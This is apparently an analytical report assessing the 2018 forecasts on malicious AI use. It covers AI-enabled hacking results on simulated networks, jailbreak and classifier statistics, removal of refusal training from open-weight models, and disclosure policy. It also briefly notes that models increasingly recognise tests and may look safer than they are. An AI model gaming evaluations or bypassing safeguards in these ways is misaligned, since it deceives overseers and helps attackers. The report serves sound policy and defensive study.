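Forged video also appeared within the period the report forecast. In March 2022 hackers placed a fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, on a Ukrainian news site. It showed him telling soldiers to lay down their arms, but it was crude, and Zelensky quickly said it was fake. In January 2024 a forged voice was used in an election, when thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden and discouraged them from voting in the primary.

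*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also forecast that propagandists would send personalised messages to voters in closely fought districts. Campaigns can now produce such messages, but nobody has shown that they decided an election. That would be hard to show, because voters see thousands of other messages and researchers rarely know who saw which ones. On the evidence so far, the forecast about forgery has held up better than the one about persuasion.

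### Biological misuse

Biology is the largest gap in the 2018 forecasts. By 2026 it was one of Anthropic's seven areas of harm and a central concern of AI policy.

The omission is understandable, because the 2018 report's recurring argument about costs suits attacks that criminals repeat thousands of times, while someone who wants to start an epidemic needs to succeed only once. The danger there is that AI could give people knowledge they lack, and in 2018 no AI system could discuss laboratory work with a beginner.

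Anthropic's biological cases involve research whose purpose can be hard to judge. In a report carried by WDBO, the company says one line of work could "certainly" help with vaccines and treatments but could also make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic also says that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were far too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. It therefore aimed their safeguards mostly at novices.

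This seems to clash with the company's own weapons-related trial, in which Opus 4 improved people's performance considerably. Both can be true if beginners gain much more than experts, which is plausible, since a model can teach a beginner things that an expert already knows. AI has not played an important part in any publicly known biological attack, so the concern is based on models' capabilities and what some people would like to do.

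### What AI can do in tests

Tests often show that a misuse is possible before criminals are known to have carried it out. On 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. Juelich notes that the plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities. This shows that the chatbots' safeguards can fail, but not that a terrorist would do better with such a plan than with one from another source.

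The most striking hacking test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range simulating a small, weakly defended company network. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours, and the model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

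AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The designers of the earlier range had planted a route for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research area without human help.

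The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

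The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, the successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." For comparison, Brundage and colleagues described a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, whose winning hacking program did poorly against human experts.

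The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended. One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. Most importantly, although automatic security software was running, no person or AI investigated its warnings or removed the intruder.

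This matters because AI attackers are noisy, and noise had little consequence on Zero Energy. The NCSC says today's hacking frameworks are easy to detect, and a median run of 15 hours would give a company's security staff time to react.

In the phishing example, whether an attack is profitable depends heavily on the defenders. At $168 an attempt and near-certain success, almost any company would be worth attacking. If active defenders stopped 99 attempts in 100, each successful attack would have to bring in $16,800 for the attacker to break even, which would protect many small shops but few large companies. No one has measured the real success rate, and an attacker would also have to pay to find targets and get round the safeguards.

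The security company Irregular also tested models on real software and hardware. It reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of its hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". This fits AISI's finding of a large jump, but it also suggests that GPT-6 Astra still could not breach the best-protected systems.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety framework. A model can qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this, and AISI considers that the results support the rating.

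Models' hacking ability is also growing quickly. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The newer figure implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, rather than nearly threefold, and later models have exceeded even that projection. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which told all organisations that the risk calculation had changed.

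### How much does AI add?

The main dispute is whether AI lets attackers do much more than they could without it. Anthropic looks for gains in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed groups and individuals. CyberScoop read Anthropic's report the same way, citing, among other examples, a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing tools for exploiting software flaws.

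The NCSC seems much less impressed. It wrote in a November blog post that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the hacking frameworks offered no new capability. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. Yet in the same post the NCSC credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failure at once and cost little to run.

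The NCSC and Anthropic mostly agree about the facts. The NCSC says that AI has not given criminals new kinds of attack, and Anthropic says that it lets fewer and less skilled people carry out the old kinds. The 2018 argument about costs did not depend on new techniques. It is still uncertain how many attacks now happen that would not have happened without AI.

Anthropic's cases don't show how much difference AI made, because its investigators can see what someone did with Claude but not what the same person would have managed with older software and a few accomplices. They acknowledge that criminals were already searching the internet for ways into networks, stealing data and selling access before AI.

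The rise the NCSC has observed is also hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies suffer 1,000 attacks a month and that the number involving AI goes from 100 to 300. If the total stays at 1,000, attackers have just changed tools. If it rises to 1,200, AI has probably added some attacks. The agency may also be getting better at recognising AI's involvement, which would raise the count even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

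Several years of data on victims would help a great deal in judging the forecast. If AI makes tailored attacks cheap, criminals should shift towards smaller companies and poorer people, and should exploit newly announced flaws sooner. If the victims and the time taken to exploit new flaws look much as they did in 2023, AI is mainly saving criminals some work.

An experiment could give an answer sooner. Researchers could ask similar teams, some novices and some professionals, to break into the same network, and give AI to only half of the teams. AISI did not measure how much its models could help a human attacker. Zero Energy would suit such a comparison if security staff were watching the network. Researchers could also track what an attacker does after a company bans them. If the attacker continues at the same pace with another model, that company's model added little, even if AI in general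 added a lot.

Large terrorist attacks are too rare for counts to show much about AI's effect. In Boko Haram's case, researchers could compare the dates when different units started using AI with records of their attacks. For biological weapons, the best available evidence comes from trials in which people attempt parts of the work with and without a model, but the results are easy to misread. If a novice has an 80% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project, the chance of completing all ten is about 11%. If AI modestly improves the chance at each step, to 90%, the overall chance roughly triples, to about 35%. But if one step requires practical skill that no chatbot can teach, and the novice has only a 5% chance of completing it, the overall chance can't exceed 5%, however good the advice on the other nine.

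## What were researchers and companies asked to change, and have they?

The leading developers of 2026 do a lot of red teaming and private reporting of flaws, two of the practices that Brundage and colleagues recommended or raised for study in 2018. Two others, mathematical proof and secure chips, have done little so far to prevent misuse, and professional norms have changed mainly when employees protested or quit. The biggest change in practice is that developers now put filters and checks between a powerful model and the people who would misuse it, an approach the 2018 report only sketched.

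### Red teaming

A red team agrees with an organisation beforehand on what it may attack, and afterwards explains which attacks worked so that the organisation can fix the weaknesses. Sometimes a "blue team" defends at the same time. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended such exercises partly because so many of its concerns were hypothetical. Contests would show how much skill an attack takes, and the report wanted them to include tricking people as well as exploiting software.

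Testers can switch off a modern AI model's safeguards and measure what it can do, as AISI did on its simulated company network. They can also leave the safeguards on and try to get forbidden help. A developer needs both results, because safeguards that can be bypassed hardly matter if the model can't help with anything dangerous.

Outside organisations such as AISI and Irregular now test leading models, which partly answers the 2018 question of who should do this testing. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), the last of whom co-wrote the 2018 report, ask for more than that report did. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want red teaming before release, capability thresholds fixed in advance, and a way to shut the system down. The new report comes from a programme of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and its contributors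 include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, so these measures have at least some support inside Chinese companies.

Another question in the 2018 report was whether red teaming can find most serious flaws. The statistics are discouraging. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls below 5% only when *np* reaches about 3. So 3,000 attempts in a row could fail even if the attack works one time in a thousand, and a popular service handles many millions of requests. Real attackers also share what they learn and concentrate on whatever looks promising, so the real situation is probably worse.

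Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A model that recognises a test might perform worse, or refuse more often, than it would for a real criminal, which would make it look safer than it is.

### The layers of a safeguard

The 2018 report did not settle how well a provider could distinguish malicious use from ordinary use. Developers now use several layers of safeguards because each one misses some malicious use.

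The innermost layer is *refusal training*. After a model learns to produce text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But the right answer often depends on who is asking. A nurse, for example, may have a legitimate reason to ask how a poison works.

*Classifiers* are separate AI systems that look for prohibited content. One checks the customer's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. The second check matters because a harmless-looking request can still lead to a dangerous answer.

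Account monitoring covers many conversations at once, so it can distinguish an ordinary question about login systems from an effort to collect passwords from dozens of organisations in two days. Anthropic found the misuse cases it described in September 2026 through this kind of monitoring. If human investigators confirm the abuse, the company closes the account. It may also tell the victims, other AI companies or the authorities, who can take steps it can't, such as making an arrest.

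Anthropic has published fairly detailed figures on its classifiers, which mainly guard against chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers sent 10,000 machine-written attack prompts to a Claude model. With refusal training alone, 86% succeeded, and the classifiers cut that to 4.4%. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing required and 0.38 percentage points to the share of ordinary requests refused. The company then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and four of 339 participants got through all eight levels within a week. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that added only about 1% to computing and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers found one serious weakness in 1,700 hours of red teaming.

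Dangerous requests are so rare that, even at these low error rates, most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10 million daily requests are dangerous (these traffic figures are invented) and a classifier catches 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, it also blocks about 38,000 harmless requests, and with 0.05%, about 5,000. Even at the lower rate, 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. Most customers would rarely notice, but a vaccine researcher, whose questions resemble the forbidden ones, might be blocked every day. The published averages don't show this difference. Because most alarms would be false, a company shouldn't close an account over a single one.

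Monitoring and bans matter most against people who persist. At a success rate of 4.4%, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If each blocked attempt carried a 10% chance of a ban (another invented figure), the chance of succeeding before being banned would be only about 32%, however many attempts the person had planned. Attackers open new accounts, so the real benefit is smaller.

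Other measurements suggest that safeguards have improved without becoming reliable. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that a monitor for its o3 model flagged about 99% of the dangerous biology conversations from its own red teaming, though that test left out people who try again after a refusal. AISI, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, said it had found a universal *jailbreak* in every system it tested, meaning a way to get the model to break its safety rules on almost any forbidden question. But between two models released six months apart, the time AISI's experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, which is a big obstacle for an amateur, though less of one for a well-funded team.

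None of these figures shows how much real misuse the safeguards prevent, because developers can count only the people they catch.

Companies also have to decide when to call the police. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had banned the account of a person who, months later, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Staff had considered alerting the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. With a lower threshold, companies would hand over the private conversations of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Brundage and colleagues asked how well a provider could detect malicious use, but said little about what it should do next.

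### Reporting flaws privately

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the public does not yet know about, so defenders have had no days to prepare. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds one tells the software's maker privately, and the two agree on a date to release the details together with the fix. The 2018 report raised the question of whether AI systems needed a similar procedure, and whether companies would pay rewards for finding AI flaws as they already did for ordinary software flaws.

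Anthropic and OpenAI have each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons, but they treat jailbreaks differently from other security flaws. OpenAI excludes them from its policy on security vulnerabilities and asks people to report them through separate channels. This makes some sense, because no single faulty line of code causes a jailbreak. The usual "patch", which the 2018 authors had trouble imagining, is to retrain a classifier or the model itself. When the model runs on the developer's own computers, that protects every customer at once.

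The 2018 report also raised the possibility that people should presume AI systems are vulnerable, which might make private disclosure unnecessary. AISI's results support that presumption, but they don't support dropping private disclosure, because knowing how to exploit a system helps an attacker much more than knowing that it can be exploited.

Disclosure has changed more for ordinary software, where AI now finds flaws. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced rules for reporting flaws that the company finds in other people's products, and the company's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) explicitly covers flaws that AI agents discover.

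The difficulty is volume. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and small teams or volunteers often maintain it. In June 2026 OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a programme in which engineers check the AI's findings before passing them on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced it, concedes that "discovery alone does not protect users". According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week produced hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, but only 64 proposed code changes. (Many other findings were still going through private disclosure.)

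### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026 it had two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, which under certain conditions let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. In the worse of the two, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid.

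The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says a developer noticed the first signs of this flaw in 2024 while repairing something else. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party add-ons, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

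AI-assisted research ended the argument by showing how bad the flaw was. The main events of 2026 were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security company Calif starts auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same underlying cause |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to attack |
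| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 20 October | News of the flaws leaks, and PHP moves the release from 22 to 21 October |
| 21 October | The software supplier Chainguard ships the fix early, and PHP publishes its own some hours later |
| 29 October | News reports mention at least six successful attacks |

The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks and then came out in several places on one day. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, lists an anonymous forum post, leaked screenshots and a short video of the attack. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details website owners needed to know what to do.

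Chainguard had received the fix in confidence because it distributes PHP to its customers, but it published the fix more than six hours before the coordinated release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he did so because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called this a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*, notes that Amazon traced attempts back to 17 October. Both could be right about the facts, since attackers can attempt to exploit a bug without having a working exploit. Early publication protects the publisher's own customers, but it also lets attackers compare the repaired version with the old one while everyone else waits for the fix.

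In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the case with a 2008 flaw in the internet's address system. Its discoverer, Dan Kaminsky, begged other researchers not to speculate in public, and the details stayed secret until 13 days after the patches came out. AI makes that kind of request much less useful. According to Lorenc, Chainguard's engineers needed only one researcher's remark that PHP would soon announce a flaw to track it down the same night with a leading AI model. Moussouris concludes that a hint amounts to disclosure if the person hearing it is skilled enough.

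A flaw also gets harder to keep secret as more people find it. If each organisation that knows about it has a 2% chance of leaking (an invented figure), the chance that none of them leaks is 82% with 10 organisations and 36% with 50. A shorter embargo would help, but the PHP team needed the ten weeks. It had to repair a deep flaw in four versions of the language, and it had few people who understood that part of the code. Since July the team had also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, while publishing 15 genuine flaws.

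The damage was smaller than many people feared. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. A day later, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By 29 October, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. Another firm, Dream, said suspected Chinese attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw to break into servers affiliated with the US government.

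Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It is hard to tell because taking sites offline and hurriedly patching them also removed the targets. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, considers a wave of mass hacks "largely averted".

The case is moderately encouraging for the 2018 proposal, because private reporting gave the defenders ten weeks they would not have had if Calif had published in August. But the organisation that had to make the repair was the weak point. The security team has begun, but not finished, changing its process so that a majority can decide, and the foundation has brought in more people. Similar changes in 2024 might have prevented the emergency.

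### Mathematical proof and secure chips

Formal verification tries to show that a program has no flaws, whereas testing can only reveal flaws. An engineer writes a precise description of what the program must do, called the *specification*, and proves that the program does it for every possible input, with a computer checking each step. Brundage and colleagues pointed to two successes: a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, and seL4, the small core of an operating system.

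The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI models can now write long computer-checked proofs, which should greatly reduce the human work needed, so verification may become a realistic way to rule out memory errors like the one in PHP.

Proving things about an AI model is harder. Resistance to small changes in an image is one property that people can state exactly. If a network *f* classifies an image *x* correctly, the aim is to prove that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ that differs from *x* by no more than a small amount ε. Many networks consist of simple units that are either on or off, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 2017 researchers verified some networks of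 this size by ruling out huge groups of combinations at once, but today's language models are far larger, with billions of adjustable numbers.

Another obstacle besides size is that no one knows how to write "does not help a criminal" as a formula, because whether an answer helps a criminal depends on the purpose of the person asking. Many participants at the 2017 workshop doubted that anyone could verify AI systems. So far they have been right, since no frontier developer has published a proof that its model will refuse dangerous requests.

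The report's ideas for secure hardware were mostly about preventing theft. Besides the copy-proof chip, it discussed chips that record what they run, or that stop working if anyone tampers with them. An organisation could build a rule into such a chip to convince outsiders that it would follow that rule.

Part of this now exists. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can keep a model encrypted while it runs, so that even the computer's owner can't read it, and can produce a signed statement about the chip's state. Developers can also slow down thieves more cheaply by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold their models, as Anthropic did when it tightened its security in May 2025. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take nearly 12 days, which gives security staff time to notice.

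These measures protect the model itself but don't stop a paying customer from using it to help commit a crime. They matter for misuse mainly because a thief could run a stolen copy without the other safeguards.

### Education, standards and dissent

The 2018 report suggested that ethics teaching might prepare researchers to decide when to hold a technology back. It acknowledged that nobody had studied the long-term effect of such teaching on AI researchers' decisions, and that engineers in other fields sometimes treated it as a formality.

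In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, made the best-known attempt to set a professional norm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harm. It replaced the requirement with a checklist the next year. The requirement made thousands of researchers think about misuse at least briefly, but they wrote the statement after finishing the work, whereas the 2018 report had recommended that they consider misuse when choosing what to work on. They could also write that the question did not apply.

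Company standards have become more specific. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document describing how they plan to manage risks from more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary. The 2018 report raised the question of whether ethical standards should include reporting and accountability, and both are still weak. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

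The 2018 report raised only questions about whistleblowing, namely how well legal protections had worked in other fields and whether they could help with AI. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their shares. OpenAI dropped the condition. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns and a promise not to retaliate. They argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. This argument applies well to misuse, because an engineer who knows that a company has released a model with a badly tested filter may have no illegal act to report.

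Employees have since become bolder. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

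These protests concern AI risk in general, and much of the worry is about systems that people can't control, so the protests are only indirect evidence about misuse by criminals and terrorists. But they show that many employees will now criticise their industry in public, which is part of the culture of responsibility that the 2018 report called for.

Whether resigning helps is less clear. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, urged safety-minded staff on 8 October to leave the frontier companies. Departures attract attention and may make it harder for a company to recruit. But the people most likely to leave over safety are also the most likely to insist on another week of red teaming, and their replacements may insist less. Much depends on whether those who leave had real influence at the company.

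### Does voluntary practice survive competition?

Nearly all the measures in this section are voluntary, and competition could push companies to drop them. Safeguards cost money, take time and annoy some customers, while mostly protecting strangers. A company that skips safeguards can release products sooner and charge less, so its rivals have to do the same or lose business.

Decent evidence supports this objection. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. The same month OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to say so publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop training more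 capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. The company reasoned, almost exactly as the objection predicts, that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on.

Developers can point to evidence on the other side. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 after it did badly in alignment tests, and Anthropic has postponed training its next model. In October Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* describes an August 2026 letter in which the heads of OpenAI,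 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations jointly called for stronger protection against AI-enabled attacks.

The letter is weak evidence because the companies gave up very little by signing it. The shelved model is better evidence, since OpenAI gave up a planned release at a time of intense competition. The record suggests that companies' willingness to change depends heavily on how much they must give up. A filter that uses 1% more computing will probably survive competition, and it also protects the developer from scandal. A company that stops training while rivals continue could lose its position, and promises of that kind have not lasted.

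The objection is also stronger for the industry as a whole than for any one company. The developers with the best-documented safeguards are mostly market leaders, which have a reputation to lose and money to spend on testing. Smaller companies trying to catch up have less of both. Attackers can choose the least protected model that is good enough for their purpose. The AI-assisted attacks the NCSC described in November 2026 mostly relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access.

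## Should dangerous models and findings be shared openly?

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues thought there might be a case for sharing some AI research less freely, but they did not recommend secrecy. They listed four ways to restrict sharing without choosing between them. Developers have since tried several of these, and restriction does delay attackers' access to new abilities. In hacking, it takes about four to seven months for someone to publish a comparable model that anyone can download.

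### The options in the 2018 report

A research team can choose how much of its work to share. It can describe a result vaguely, publish an outline of the program, release the full code, or release a trained model with a tutorial. Each step reduces the skill and computing power that other people need to reproduce the result. Many teams in 2018 shared only part of their work, for example by publishing an algorithm without the settings that made it work well. Leaving out such details makes more work for criminals and honest students alike.

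Under *pre-publication risk assessment*, researchers would consider what might happen if a new capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. Computer security researchers often do this already, publishing enough to prove that a flaw is real but not a finished attack tool. Brundage and colleagues suggested that software that imitates a particular person's voice might be too risky to release in full. Holding it back would mainly stop people who can use such a tool but can't build one. Withholding work also slows research, including research on defences. Researchers who wait may be beaten to publication by a rival, so Brundage and colleagues imagined an institution that would delay a paper while recording who had made the discovery.

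Central access, where customers use a model on the provider's computers, lets a provider limit large-scale abuse and take legal action against customers who break its terms. But it keeps well-meaning researchers from taking the technology apart, and it concentrates power. The provider or one of its employees could misuse the system or hide a backdoor in it from customers. Some participants at the 2017 workshop considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The report mostly set that concern aside because it covered only direct misuse.

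A third option was to share dangerous capabilities only with trusted organisations, which might have to show good security or accept random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks in groups of this kind. Members could still check each other's work without giving outsiders access. However, someone has to decide who is trustworthy, and small or foreign organisations could easily be left out. Each new member also adds to the risk of a leak, as the PHP team found in October 2026.

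Finally, AI researchers could borrow norms from other dual-use fields. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* praises the way biologists debated gain-of-function research, in which scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to study it. Biologists restrict very few papers, so the restrictions do little harm to their field. If AI researchers restricted many papers, they would need new institutions to balance the interests of everyone affected.

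*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also warned that companies might cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy that protected their business. It said that anyone who restricted research should explain why in public, so that others could judge the reasons.

### GPT-2

The first well-known trial came a year later, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text fairly convincingly. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned from about 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a version of the model less than a tenth the size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 report, helped write the announcement.

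OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It also hoped to give researchers time to discuss how to publish more powerful models. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that the decision might be wrong.

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, of Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Others suspected a publicity stunt, especially after newspapers described the model as too dangerous to release. Critics also pointed out that academics couldn't check OpenAI's claims or study defences without the model, while a well-funded propagandist could build their own.

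OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. Before the full release, it shared the model with a few universities, whose researchers studied how believable readers found its text and whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. But two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own model of the same size in August. They estimated that anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

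This outcome doesn't settle the argument, because GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, or propagandists may not have thought its rambling text was worth the trouble. The delay produced some useful research, but the copy shortened the delay from nine months to six. The decision probably mattered most as a precedent. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through central access.

### Restricted release in 2026

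Developers now restrict models mainly because of their hacking and biology capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations received the preview.

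On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and made one of them, Claude Fable 5, available to the public. When a customer asks it about certain sensitive topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of those requests would be harmless. A biologist whose harmless question is flagged by mistake therefore still gets an answer, but a worse one.

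Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. This combines two options from the 2018 report by giving everyone central access and trusted parties fuller access.

A company that calls its own product dangerous also advertises it, which was one of the complaints about GPT-2. The evidence of danger is better for Mythos Preview, which AISI independently tested and found could take over a small simulated company network. Developers also give up more by holding a model back now. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company in October by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months, which could be most of a developer's lead in such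 a fast-moving market.

Anthropic went further in November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause has already delayed some launches, though it applies only to new models.

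The pause is a commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic decides for itself when the filters are good enough. The pause also doesn't bind competitors. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers will use that one, and Anthropic will face more pressure to end the pause.

### Why open weights limit this approach

A developer that offers only central access to a model can correct a mistake. When the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could withdraw the model. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, explains that the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have this option. The weights are a file that is very expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, and once people have downloaded it, the developer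 can't recall, repair or supervise the copies.

Refusal training is part of a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo it by training the model further. According to RUSI, the research group Palisade did this to a small version of Meta's Llama 3 in about five minutes, on a single chip, for less than a dollar. A version almost nine times as large took well under an hour. Today's best open models are much bigger, so undoing their refusal training would cost more, but probably still very little compared with building them. Some models refuse little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set.

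Classifiers are separate from the model, so they protect an open model only if whoever runs it chooses to use them. Many companies host open models and charge customers for access. RUSI checked the public documentation of five prominent hosts and found none that described a mandatory filter on every request and answer, so a criminal can look for a host that doesn't require one.

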